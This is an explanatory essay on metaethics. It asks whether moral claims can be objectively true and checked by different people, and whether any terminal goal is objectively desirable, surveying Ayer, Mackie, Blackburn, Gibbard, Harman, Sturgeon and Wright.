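# Can moral claims be recognised as true by everyone, and is any final goal objectively desirable?

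## What do the two questions ask?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anybody could find out. Working out which acts are wrong belongs to ordinary ethics. Two metaethical questions often come up together, so people tend to answer them as one. The first is whether moral claims, such as "slavery is wrong", are true or false in a way that different people can recognise and check. The second is whether any goal is worth having for its own sake, whatever an agent happens to want, or whether goals are only worth having for particular agents and communities.

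Someone who calls morality "objective" may have either question in mind, or both, or neither. Sometimes people mean only that nearly everyone agrees. Most of the terms below serve to distinguish these uses of the word.

### True, objective, recognisable

A sentence has a truth value if it is either true or false. "Nyx is a black cat" has one, while "shut the door" and "ouch" do not. Moral sentences appear to have truth values too. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) opens by comparing the claim about Nyx with the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise. At face value, both purport to report facts, and each is true if things are that way. But false sentences also have truth values, including astrological claims such as "Mars made him quarrelsome."

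A true claim is stance-independent if it holds regardless of anyone's attitudes towards the matter. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, the philosopher Terence Cuneo counts as a stance any attitude or attitude-like activity, "whether actual or counterfactual". The approval a perfectly informed and impartial judge would give is therefore a stance, even if no such judge exists, just as the neighbours' approval is. "Objective", in the sense relevant to both questions, means stance-independent.

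The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could believe otherwise and be wrong. Its value of $1000, however, depends on people, because if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be.

A moral claim is stance-independent if nobody's attitude makes it correct, but it can still depend on a mind in other ways. An animal's agony is a mental state, so any claim about how bad that agony is depends on a mind. The claim is still stance-independent if it isn't made correct by somebody's attitude towards the agony. (It is harder to say whether the animal's own loathing of its pain is an attitude of that kind.) Objective moral facts also need not be the same for everyone. Suppose a man believes that different castes have different duties and, when asked why, answers that the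 universe just is that way. He thinks of these moral facts as objective, although they vary from group to group. Conversely, a single standard could apply to all people everywhere and yet rest on attitudes, for instance on what one ideal spectator would approve of.

A claim is intersubjectively recognisable if different competent people, using the same method, could each find out whether it is true, even if nobody has done so yet.

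A claim can be objective without being recognisable as true, or the reverse. At noon on some day two thousand years ago, the number of birds in the air was either odd or even. Nobody's attitudes affected which it was, and no method can now recover the answer. All moral truths might be like that. A person can consistently hold that some moral judgments are objectively true and that nobody is ever justified in making one. A claim about a diamond's price, by contrast, is recognisable but not objective. Any competent dealer can check it, and dealers will agree on it, but it is true only because people value diamonds as they do.

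According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism, moral realism does not imply that anyone can know the moral facts. The entry also finds a tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting guaranteed access to them, since objective facts are the ones that everyone could get wrong. This tension arises only if the access has to be guaranteed. Chemists have good access to the fact that diamonds are carbon, without any guarantee. A defender of checkable, objective moral truths needs a method comparable to the chemists' and has to argue for it separately from realism.

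### One sentence, four readings

Take the sentence "it is bad that this animal is in agony". Philosophers have understood sentences of this kind in at least four ways, which come out roughly as follows:

1. I disapprove of this animal's being in agony.
2. Our community condemns such agony, or people reasoning under ideal conditions would condemn it.
3. This animal's agony is bad, whatever anyone thinks or would think about it.
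4. This animal, in agony! (said in a tone of horror)

The report of disapproval and the cry of horror are easy to confuse because both involve the speaker's feelings, but only the report can be true or false. Someone who says "I disapprove" without disapproving has said something false, whereas someone who fakes a cry of horror is insincere but has asserted nothing. A. J. Ayer, the British philosopher who made the cry famous in 1936, thought that "stealing money is wrong" amounts to no more than "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of voice. The word "wrong" does not appear in his version, so no question remains about what wrongness is or whether it is objective.

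If moral claims report the speaker's feelings, then, oddly, a bystander who says that the agony is bad doesn't contradict one who says that it isn't. Each may be describing his own feelings accurately, as when one person says he is hungry and another says he is not.

The remaining readings differ in what they imply if, from tomorrow, everybody on earth is indifferent to the pain of animals. If badness is what the community condemns, the pain stops being bad. If badness is what people would condemn under ideal conditions (if they were fully rational, say, or impartial, or had all the facts), the pain may well still be bad, because a whole community can be mistaken about what its members would think if they reasoned better. This idealised reading provides much of what people want from objectivity, but it still makes badness depend on a hypothetical stance. Only on the last reading would the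 pain be bad even if every actual and idealised judge were indifferent to it.

The words are the same in all four cases, so two people can agree that the agony is bad without sharing a view of what that claim means.

### The main positions

Most of the named positions in metaethics amount to a preference among these readings, together with a view on whether the world contains anything to make the preferred reading true. "Moral realism", in its minimal sense, is the view that some moral claims, taken literally, are true. Robust realists add that these claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The label is loose enough that the philosopher Crispin Wright, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, remarked that someone who announces herself a realist has probably "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". The usual divisions are these:

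- Non-naturalist realists hold that some moral claims are objectively true, and that the facts behind them are not the kind that science studies.
- Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts under another description, so that being good might turn out to be the same thing as being pleasant, much as being water turned out to be the same thing as being H2O.
- Constructivists hold that moral claims are true when they follow from what agents would accept from a suitable point of view, such as that of fully rational or impartial people.
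- Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group, as driving at a certain speed is illegal only under some legal system.
- Error theorists hold that moral claims aim at truth and all miss, because nothing in the world has the properties that people ascribe when they call things right or wrong.
- Expressivists hold that the job of a moral sentence is to voice an attitude, and not to describe anything.

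The borders between these positions are not sharp. A naturalist who identifies goodness with whatever a person approves of treats it as a natural fact but gives up objectivity. Philosophers also disagree over whether constructivists are realists. Sayre-McCord (2013) holds in *Realism, Moral* that the answer depends on whether realism requires moral facts that are independent of rational agents.

### What for?

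The second question is about goals, and the simplest way to approach it is to keep asking someone "what for?". The Scottish philosopher David Hume gives an example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals* (1751). A man asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he will answer that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. In a second version, the man wants health so that he can work, wants to work for the money, and wants the money for pleasure, but can give no further reason for wanting pleasure.

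The last item in such a chain is a terminal goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. The earlier items are instrumental goals, which the agent pursues because of what they lead to. Aristotle argued in *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people chose every end for the sake of another, the series would never stop and desire would have no object. This is a good argument that each chain ends somewhere, but it gives no reason to think that all chains end in the same place. Aristotle believed that human action does have a single final end, happiness, but he explicitly allowed for several when he began his search. He also noticed that the same thing can be both a terminal and an instrumental goal. People choose wealth and flutes only as means, but they choose honour and pleasure partly for their own sake and partly in the hope of being happy.

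One way to test whether someone wants a thing for its own sake, as a terminal goal, is to remove its consequences and see whether they still want it. In the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone who pockets his car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then puts them back on the table when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate. The test can mislead, because other goals can outweigh a terminal one. A man who wants his sister to live would not save her if her recovery would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, but this hardly shows that he valued her life only as a means.

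The same essay has a small calculation that is useful for a different purpose. The sister has pneumonia. Her brother assigns the number 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. (Such an assignment of numbers to outcomes, representing what an agent prefers, is a utility function.) With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. Multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding up gives:

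- penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- no penicillin: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So he gives her the drug. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities would change and he would no longer choose the drug, but the 1 and the 0 would stay the same because they are inputs to the calculation. The arithmetic has no bearing on whether a sister's survival deserves the 1. A brother who hated her could swap the two numbers, calculate correctly, and withhold the penicillin.

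The arithmetic leaves out the difference between the desired and the desirable. Calling a thing desired describes somebody's psychology, whereas calling it desirable means that it is worth desiring. The word's ending is misleading, because "visible" means "able to be seen", which suggests that "desirable" means "able to be desired". "Regrettable" is a better comparison, because a regrettable decision is one that merits regret. Philosophers often make the same distinction by talking about reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something, whereas a motive explains what someone does. Jealousy may explain why a man reads his wife's letters without counting in favour of reading them.

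Hume moves quickly from one side of this distinction to the other. When the man has no more answers to give, Hume concludes that something must be "desirable on its own account" because it agrees with human sentiment. This step is harmless for Hume, since he thinks sentiment is what makes ends worth pursuing. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an objectively desirable goal, because the end of a "what for?" chain only shows what an agent cares about most basically, and the hateful brother's chain also has an end.

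More precisely, the second question is whether any terminal goal is worth having for every agent, regardless of what that agent or anyone else wants. "Desirable" is an evaluative word like "bad", so "an end to suffering is desirable" can be read in the same four ways as the sentence about the animal. It amounts to a yes to the second question only on the stance-independent reading.

### Why a true moral claim may leave someone cold

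Suppose it is objectively true that the animal's agony is bad, and everyone can check this. Suppose also that a woman checks, agrees, and asks what it has to do with her.

She might mean that she feels no pull to do anything about it. Some philosophers think this is impossible, because nobody sincerely judges a thing bad without having at least some motive to oppose it. Others reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism reports, that a person may be so depressed, weak-willed or evil that she judges sincerely and remains unmoved. This dispute is about her psychology. She might instead be asking whether the badness of the agony gives her, with the concerns she actually has, any normative reason to care. Feeling moved is neither necessary nor sufficient for having such a reason.

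A driver can easily check that parking on a certain street is illegal, accept this completely, and still wonder what reason the law gives him not to park there. Many people feel that morality must be different, and that a moral requirement gives everyone a reason to comply, whether or not they care about it. As Sayre-McCord describes their case, many error theorists hold that to call an act wrong is to ascribe to it a property that gives everyone decisive reason to avoid it, whatever their interests or concerns. They then argue that nothing has any such property. Some realists reply that moral claims don't presuppose this much. If they are right, there can be many moral truths that give some people no reason to care. Other realists try to keep the connection between moral truth and reasons for everyone, for instance by identifying right acts with those that accord with rules everyone has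 reason to support. This would secure the connection, but they would have to show that there are such rules, and the truth of a moral claim does not by itself supply them.

Even then, the sentence about the animal mentions no agent and doesn't establish who has a reason to help. If every agent does have such a reason, it may be slight. An agent can also have some reason to relieve an animal's pain without having reason to adopt ending suffering as a terminal goal, let alone to rank it above every other goal.

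Conversely, a goal might be worth having on non-moral grounds (perhaps understanding the world, or being free from pain oneself) even if no moral claim were true. An error theorist about morality still accepts some non-moral evaluations, such as that an argument is good or a conclusion justified. To deny that any goal is worth having, an error theorist would need a second argument, against reasons and value in general.

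## Do moral sentences have truth values at all?

Nobody can find out whether a moral claim is true if moral sentences are neither true nor false. A. J. Ayer argued that they are neither, treating "stealing money is wrong" as equivalent to "Stealing money!!". His argument appears in the sixth chapter of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), reprinted online as *Extract 9* (2017).

### Ayer's argument

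Ayer wanted to defend the verification principle, a claim about meaning that he shared with the logical positivists of Vienna. On this principle a sentence states something only if it is analytic (true because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried") or if some possible observation would count for or against it. Moral sentences threatened to be an exception, since they look like statements and no obvious observation bears on them. Ayer's way out was to argue that they state nothing:

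1. A sentence states something only if it is analytic or empirically verifiable.
2. "Stealing is wrong" is not analytic.
3. It does not mean the same as any claim that observation could test.
4. Moral intuition is not a way of testing it either.
5. So "stealing is wrong" states nothing, and is neither true nor false.

Steps 3 and 4 need the most argument. For step 3, Ayer considers empirical claims that "wrong" might stand for, such as that people generally disapprove of the act, that the speaker disapproves of it, or that it fails to produce the most happiness. He rejects them all with the same test. If "wrong" meant "generally disapproved of", a person who said that some generally approved acts are wrong would be contradicting himself, but he isn't. A man can also confess without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is bad, so "wrong" can't mean that the speaker disapproves.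 For step 4, Ayer points out that what seems intuitively certain to one person seems doubtful or false to another, so an appeal to intuition can't test a moral claim unless there is some way to decide between conflicting intuitions.

He concludes that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", and adds only a tone of voice and some pressure on the listener. "It is your duty to tell the truth" works partly as a command, while "it is good to tell the truth" is hardly more than a suggestion.

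The philosopher G. E. Moore had already objected to theories on which moral claims report feelings. Two such reports don't conflict, he argued, but a man who calls thrift a virtue and a man who calls it a vice seem to be disputing. Ayer saw that the objection also applied to his own theory, and he accepted that people never really dispute about values. In his view, they argue about facts, such as what the agent intended or what the act led to, and hope that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude. If it doesn't, each says that the other has an undeveloped moral sense, and they resort to abuse.

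Ayer is right that many moral quarrels end with both sides out of arguments, but this doesn't show that moral sentences lack truth values. Two people arguing about whether the number of birds in the air was odd at noon on some ancient day would also run out of arguments, even though one of them would be right.

### Trouble with the verification principle

Ayer never found a wording of the verification principle that excluded anything. His 1936 version required only that a sentence, together with some auxiliary premises, entail an observation statement that the auxiliary premises don't entail alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains why this fails. "Stealing is wrong" and the auxiliary premise "if stealing is wrong, this kettle is hot" together entail that the kettle is hot, and the auxiliary premise alone does not. So "stealing is wrong" passes the test,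 as would any other sentence.

In the second edition (1946) he restricted the auxiliaries. A statement is now directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails a further one that they don't entail by themselves. It is indirectly verifiable if, with the help of premises that are analytic or already verifiable, it entails something directly verifiable that those premises don't entail alone. This shuts out the premise about the kettle. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed how to get round it. Let S be "stealing is wrong", and let O1, O2 and O3 be unrelated observation statements, say that the kettle is hot, that the cat is asleep and that the window is open. Now consider this compound:

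(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

Add O1 to it. Since the kettle is hot, the left-hand side is false, so the right-hand side must hold and the window is open. The compound is therefore directly verifiable. Now add S instead. This makes the right-hand side false, so the cat is asleep, and S counts as indirectly verifiable. (The step fails if O2 already follows from the compound alone. But then O2 follows from "O3 and not-S", which makes not-S directly verifiable, so Ayer has to let in "stealing is not wrong".)

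An older complaint is that the principle fails its own test. It doesn't seem to be true by definition and no observation would confirm it, so by its own standard it states nothing. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, calls this perhaps the most common objection, and quotes a passage from Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, that suggests an answer. Carnap preferred to present the principle as a proposal that the language of science should admit only sentences with some connection to possible observations. A proposal can't refute itself, because it isn't true or false. But it also can't establish that an English sentence lacks a truth value, and anyone who wants to go on asking whether stealing is wrong can reject it.

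The principle still has defenders. Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, argues for a version based on whether evidence could raise or lower a sentence's probability. On this version, whether a sentence is meaningful depends on the choice of language and probabilities, so different choices may give different verdicts. This makes it easier to defend than Ayer's principle but much less useful to him, because he needed an unqualified verdict that moral sentences lack factual meaning.

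*Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (2010) recounts that when Ayer was asked in 1979 what was wrong with his book, he answered that "nearly all of it was false". Yet he never gave up its account of moral language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had come to say that this account would survive the collapse of his positivism, and he turned out to think that moral judgements are unverifiable because they state no facts, rather than the other way round. In that case the account never really rested on the five-step argument, and refuting the verification principle doesn't refute the account.

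### What later expressivists added

Later expressivists had better reasons than the verification principle. If moral sentences voice attitudes, nobody has to explain what sort of property wrongness is or how people detect it. It also becomes less puzzling that a person who sincerely judges an act wrong usually feels some pull against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a further consideration. People happily defer to experts about plate tectonics, but they are uneasy about someone who adopts a moral view because an expert told him to. This makes sense if a moral view is an attitude. (It would also make sense if people simply couldn't agree on who the moral experts are.)

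The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, who developed his view independently of Ayer, thought that moral words both describe things and express the speaker's attitudes. Moral disagreements are often heated and hard to settle, and he thought this was because people's attitudes clash, even when their beliefs don't. Two friends who want to spend an evening together but prefer different places disagree in this way, although neither has said anything false.

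Carnap treated "killing is evil" as a plain command, "do not kill", which leaves nothing to reason about. R. M. Hare kept the idea of a command but required it to be universal. For Hare, a man who calls an act wrong is telling everyone, himself included, never to do anything relevantly similar. If he condemns his neighbour for reading private letters and then reads his wife's, he has to find a relevant difference between the cases or withdraw the condemnation. Hare can therefore require consistency in moral argument without assuming that there are moral facts.

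In Allan Gibbard's more complex version, from 1990, someone who calls an action rational is, roughly, expressing acceptance of a system of norms that permits it. Gibbard defines wrongness in terms of blame, and holds that an agent deserves blame when it would be rational for the agent to feel guilt and for others to feel resentment. So a judgement that stealing is wrong expresses a state of mind about norms for guilt and resentment. This is more specific than a cry of horror, which could express either moral disapproval or disgust.

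### Tormenting the cat

All these accounts start from someone calling something wrong. But people also use moral words without calling anything wrong. The philosopher Peter Geach made this into the best-known objection to expressivism. Philosophers often call it the Frege-Geach problem, because Geach credited the underlying point to the logician Gottlob Frege. Geach's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives it, is this:

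1. If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion. Suppose that "tormenting the cat is bad" in line 2 expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. The same words can't express disapproval in line 1, because a person who enjoys tormenting cats could accept that line. So the words seem to change their meaning between the lines, and an argument whose words change their meaning is not valid. For example, "if something is a bank, it lends money" and "the edge of the river is a bank" don't imply that the edge of the river lends money. This problem doesn't arise if moral sentences describe things, because the words then have the same content whether or not anyone asserts them.

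Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that line 1 expresses an attitude towards attitudes. To accept it is to approve of having disapproval of the tormenting lead to disapproval of getting your brother to do it. Someone who accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of getting his brother to do it has attitudes that clash by his own standards, which Blackburn calls "a fractured sensibility".

Critics object that a clash of this kind is not a contradiction. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to say, but it could easily be true, since it may be raining without my believing it. If clashing attitudes were enough for inconsistency, then "laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" would be inconsistent too, whereas people ordinarily regard it as self-defeating but consistent. Negation raises a similar difficulty. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong disapproves of it.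 Someone who thinks stealing is not wrong lacks this disapproval, but so does someone who hasn't made up her mind. Expressivists can say that the person who thinks stealing is not wrong has a separate attitude of tolerance towards it. They then have to explain why it is inconsistent to both disapprove of something and tolerate it, which is close to what they were trying to explain originally.

Expressivists can reply by pointing to commands, which are neither true nor false but seem to have a logic. Given that it is raining, "if it is raining, take an umbrella" leads to "take an umbrella", much as "if it is raining, you will take an umbrella" leads to "you will take an umbrella". Hare used such cases to argue that sentences can have logical relations without having truth values. He was probably right, but the umbrella example doesn't show that the logic comes from clashing attitudes.

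Other expressivists have tried to give moral sentences some descriptive content that stays constant. If a speaker disapproves of all and only sour things, then "wrong" refers to sourness wherever the word occurs in her sentences. This makes the argument about the cat valid, provided that her attitudes don't change partway through it.

Gibbard's own solution is neater. He represents the content of a moral judgement as the set of combinations of a possible world and a complete system of norms that are compatible with it. If we hold the world fixed and treat "bad" simply as "forbidden", there are four systems to consider: one forbids both acts, one forbids only tormenting the cat, one forbids only getting your brother to do it, and one forbids neither. Line 1 excludes the system that forbids only the tormenting. Line 2 excludes the two systems that allow the tormenting. Only the system that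 forbids both remains, so the conclusion follows. In general, an argument is valid when no combination is compatible with both the premises and the denial of the conclusion.

Gibbard's method works formally, and it handles "and", "or" and "not" equally well. But it isn't particularly expressivist, since a relativist could use exactly the same combinations. Gibbard still has to explain why excluding a system of norms is an attitude rather than a belief with an unusual subject matter.

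### Earning the word "true"

Blackburn calls his programme quasi-realism. He starts from attitudes, without assuming that moral properties exist, and tries to earn the right to say everything that realists say, including that moral claims are true.

Moral sentences may have truth values even if they express attitudes. Minimalists about truth hold that calling a claim true adds nothing to making it. Ayer agreed: in "it is true that the kettle is hot", the words "it is true that" are superfluous. He could still deny that moral sentences are true or false only because he also denied that they are assertions. But if a sentence needs only the right grammar and a settled use in argument to be true or false, then "stealing is wrong" qualifies. Anyone prepared to say that stealing is wrong may then add that it is true that stealing is wrong, which expresses the same attitude again.

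The quasi-realist can explain other realist-sounding sentences in the same way. On this view, "it is a fact that stealing is wrong" only adds emphasis to "stealing is wrong". Even "stealing would be wrong if everyone approved of it" can express an attitude, namely disapproval of stealing that extends to situations in which people approve of it. So a quasi-realist can say today that the pain of animals would still be bad if everybody became indifferent to it tomorrow, a claim that was supposed to be available only to those who believe in stance-independent badness.

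The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that quasi-realism, if it succeeds completely, collapses into the realism it was meant to oppose. Any remaining difference between the two is most likely to be in how they explain moral thought. Everyone agrees, for instance, that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Blackburn explains this by saying that the purpose of moral judgement is to guide choices among the natural features of things, which it couldn't do if it distinguished between things with identical natural features. His explanation mentions human purposes and no moral facts. A robust realist thinks that a full account of why people judge as they do, or at least of why some of them judge correctly, must include moral facts.

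Minimal truth is little help to someone who wants to know whether moral claims can be checked. It allows each side in a dispute to call its own opinion true and the other's false, but provides no way to find out which is mistaken.

### Mackie's error theory

The Australian philosopher John Mackie agreed with the realists about what moral sentences mean. In 1977 he argued that people who make moral claims are asserting that there are objective prescriptions, demands that hold whatever anyone wants. He also argued that no such prescriptions exist. On his view, moral claims are therefore false, though most people don't realise it.

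An error theorist denies that torturing innocent people is wrong, but he also thinks that nothing is morally permissible. His denial sounds monstrous because in ordinary conversation "it isn't wrong" suggests that it is permissible. On his view, only positive moral claims, those that ascribe a moral property, are untrue. "Augustine believed that stealing pears was wrong" can still be true, since it only reports a belief.

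Mackie's most discussed argument is the one from queerness. (He has another, from the extent of moral disagreement.) In one of his formulations it concerns reasons for action, and goes roughly like this:

1. If an act is morally required of someone, she has a reason to do it that doesn't depend on her desires or purposes.
2. There are no such reasons.
3. So no act is morally required of anyone.

Mackie supports the second premise by asking where such a reason could come from. Nothing in the scientific picture of the world looks like a built-in rule of conduct. The philosopher Richard Garner similarly described moral believers as committed to "demands as real as trees and as authoritative as orders from headquarters". Such demands do seem strange, but that alone isn't much of an argument against them. The argument is stronger when backed by a theory of reasons, such as Hume's view that reasons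 for action depend in the end on what the agent cares about, but it is then only as strong as that theory.

Opponents can also reject the first premise by holding that an act may be wrong without giving every agent a reason to avoid it. Philosophers have no accepted method for deciding whether a concept carries such a commitment. The American philosopher David Lewis thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, but that loosely speaking there are things that imperfectly deserve the name "values". He said the choice between these ways of speaking was "mainly a matter of temperament".

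### Companions in guilt

Another reply is that the argument would also rule out reasons for belief. If the evidence shows that a bridge is down, a traveller has a reason to believe it, and that reason doesn't seem to depend on her desires either. So if reasons that don't depend on desires are too strange to exist, there are no reasons to believe anything, including the error theory. Terence Cuneo uses this point to defend moral realism. He argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts (facts about what people have reason to believe), and that since there are epistemic facts, there are also moral facts. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it supports moral facts by pointing to widely accepted facts that are open to the same objection.

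Christopher Cowie replies that the two cases are not alike. The traveller's reason might be just the fact that, given the evidence, the bridge is probably down. Such a fact places no demand on anyone, and error theorists don't dispute facts of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cowie for the related point that accepting Hume's view of reasons for action doesn't obviously commit anyone to a similar view of reasons for belief.

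The force of the companions-in-guilt argument therefore depends on which argument the error theorist was using. If he argued that anything that binds people regardless of their desires is too strange to exist, he needs to explain evidence without saying that it binds people in this way. If he relied on a theory about action, the traveller's belief is not a counterexample. He could also accept that nobody has any reason to believe his theory, although it is true. That position is consistent, but it is hard to see how he could then recommend the theory.

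### The case for moral truth

The best-known argument for realism is Moore's open question argument of 1903. A competent speaker can accept any description of an act in non-moral terms, such as that it produces the most pleasure, and still sensibly ask whether the act is good. If "good" just meant "produces the most pleasure", the question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is married. Moore concluded that goodness is a property distinct from any natural property.

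Ayer's step 3 is the same test, but Moore inferred from it that "good" names a special property, and Ayer that it names none. Naturalist realists reject both inferences. People could once sensibly wonder whether water was H2O, even though it was. The test shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same property. It may not even show that, because competent speakers can doubt a correct definition if it is complicated enough. Moore's argument still leaves naturalists needing to explain how anyone could discover that goodness is, for example, pleasure, since nobody can learn this from the meanings of the words alone.

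The grammar of moral talk also supports realists, at least against Ayer. People can turn "stealing is wrong" into a question, put it after "if", believe it, doubt it and call it true, just as they can with "the cat is brown". This is strong evidence that people use moral sentences to make claims. It is no evidence that any of these claims are true, since sentences about unicorns have the same grammar.

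Many realists appeal to confidence to argue that some moral claims are true, not just that they aim at truth. It seems more certain that torturing a child for fun is wrong than that any philosophical premise about what reasons depend on or what the universe could contain is true. Moore defended ordinary knowledge of the external world this way, and the same approach works against the argument from queerness. The argument is valid, so anyone who is surer that its conclusion is false than that its premises are true should reject a premise. David Brink, an American realist, holds more generally that people start out as realists in ethics and should give up realism only if it has unacceptable commitments.

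Error theorists answer that confidence is only as reliable as its source. Many people are sure that a ball shot out of a curved tube will keep curving, but it goes straight. If there is a good explanation of why people would feel certain about morality whether or not any moral claim were true, their certainty is no longer evidence. This is a serious reply, but error theorists have to supply that explanation, and its premises have to be more secure than the claim that torturing the child is wrong.

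Even if the appeal to confidence succeeds, it leaves open which premise to reject. People are certain that the torture is wrong, but much less certain that its wrongness gives every possible agent a reason regardless of desire, or that it would be wrong whatever anyone thought. So the natural premise to drop is Mackie's claim about what "wrong" commits us to. Dropping it preserves moral truth in the minimal sense but does not show that moral truth is stance-independent.

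### Which views leave a truth value?

| View | Are moral sentences true or false? | Are any positive ones true? |
|---|---|---|
| Ayer's emotivism | No | No |
| Quasi-realism | Yes, in the minimal sense | Yes, in the same sense |
| Error theory | Usually yes | No |
| Relativism and constructivism | Yes | Yes, relative to standards or to what suitable agents would accept |
| Robust realism | Yes | Yes, whatever anyone thinks or wants |

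The "usually" is there because some error theorists suspect that moral concepts are too confused for moral claims to be true or false. On one version, the concepts made sense within a religious framework that many people who use them have abandoned. On this view, unlike Ayer's, someone who says that stealing is wrong would still be making an assertion, but it would not be true because it would not say anything definite. Ayer wrote in 1984 that Mackie's theory might be closer to the truth than his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he may have been moved by how much moral claims look like assertions, and moral disagreements like real disagreements.

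## Can different people check the same moral claim?

To find out whether a diamond contains carbon, a chemist can burn it in pure oxygen and bubble the gas through limewater. If the limewater turns cloudy, the gas contains carbon dioxide, so the diamond contained carbon. Different people can share this check because anyone can follow the same written steps, repeat them, and get the same result. Even someone who hopes the diamond contains no carbon will see the limewater turn cloudy. If one chemist's limewater stays clear, the others can breathe into it through a straw. Breath contains carbon dioxide, so this shows whether the limewater is faulty without assuming anything about diamonds.

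Philosophers sometimes call a method "objective". *Varieties of Objectivity* (Kantymir, 2016) separates this use of the word from the one that concerns facts. It quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, for whom an inquiry is objective when its course is "unaffected in relevant ways by the peculiar biases" and loyalties of the people who conduct it.

People can check moral claims in some of the ways that chemists check theirs. Two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive can look for evidence that lobsters feel pain, and any competent zoologist can repeat the work. They can also point out contradictions in each other's views and compare their judgements of the same imaginary case. But suppose they agree that the lobster suffers and disagree about whether its suffering matters. They then need a way to test the person judging, like the breath through the straw, that doesn't rely on further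 moral judgements, and it is not clear that there is one.

### The proton and the cat

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman made this worry precise in 1977 by comparing two observers. A physicist watching a cloud chamber sees a vapour trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." An onlooker turns a corner, sees youths pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and thinks that this is wrong. Both judgements are immediate, and both depend on what the observer has already learned.

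Harman argued that to explain the physicist's thought, we need to mention the proton, which left the trail she saw. To explain what the onlooker thought, we need to mention the youths, the petrol, the cat, and the onlooker's upbringing. The wrongness of the act seems to add nothing to this explanation, since someone with that upbringing would have been just as horrified if there were no such thing as wrongness. Harman concluded that the physicist's observation is evidence for protons, but the onlooker's is not evidence for moral facts.

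Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist realist, replied in 1985 that Harman was mistaken about what the onlooker would have believed if the act had not been wrong. If it had not been wrong, it would also have differed in some non-moral way, since acts can't differ only morally. Perhaps the youths would have been burning a straw cat, and then the onlooker would not have thought it wrong. The onlooker's belief therefore does depend on the moral fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sturgeon also thought people explain events by moral facts all the time, for instance when they say that Hitler would not have acted as he did if he had not been depraved.

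Sturgeon is right that the test has to be the same for moral observations and for physics. Harman's supporters may object that we should keep the burning cat exactly as it is and remove only the wrongness. But if we keep the vapour trail exactly as it is and remove only the proton, the physicist still thinks that a proton went by.

But his own version of the test is too easy to pass. A man who believes that marriages between castes are wrong will judge such a wedding wrong when he sees it. On his theory, if the wedding had not been wrong, the couple would have belonged to the same caste, and he would not have objected. So his belief depends on the "moral fact" just as the onlooker's does. We can say that his moral theory is wrong only by relying on one of our own.

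The physicist also relies on theory when she says what the chamber would have shown without a proton. But she can check in other ways, such as bending the particle's path with a magnet and measuring the curve, or using a detector that works on a different principle. A colleague who distrusts cloud chambers can rely on that detector instead. The onlooker can check his moral judgement only against his other moral judgements and other people's. Sturgeon's reply therefore blocks the quick inference that moral facts explain nothing, but it doesn't give anyone a way to settle a dispute.

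A naturalist can go further and argue that if wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless suffering, then wrongness helps explain the onlooker's horror, because the cat's suffering does. But the man at the wedding doesn't accept that wrongness is such a property, and observing cats won't persuade him that it is.

The encyclopedia also describes a rejoinder by Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. Suppose someone says that burning cats is wrong, that she is justified in believing this, and that a belief is justified only if it is sensitive to the truth. She can't also say that the wrongness plays no part in explaining why she believes it. This is a fair point against people who want to keep their moral convictions while denying that moral facts help explain them, but it doesn't apply to a sceptic who doesn't claim that her moral beliefs are justified.

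### Does every dispute contain a mistake?

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright allowed that moral claims, and even claims about what is funny, may be true in the minimal sense that quasi-realists rely on. He then looked for further features that would make a subject more like physics. One is cognitive command. A subject has it if we can know in advance that every disagreement about it involves a cognitive failing in at least one party, unless the disagreement is due to vagueness or to people demanding different amounts of evidence. Such failings include missing information, bad reasoning, inattention, prejudice and poor eyesight.

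Cameras illustrate the reason for the criterion. If two cameras take different pictures of the same scene from the same spot, either one of them is faulty or something changed between the shots. If people's judgements represent the world in a similar way, then when two people disagree, either they had different information or at least one of them wasn't judging properly.

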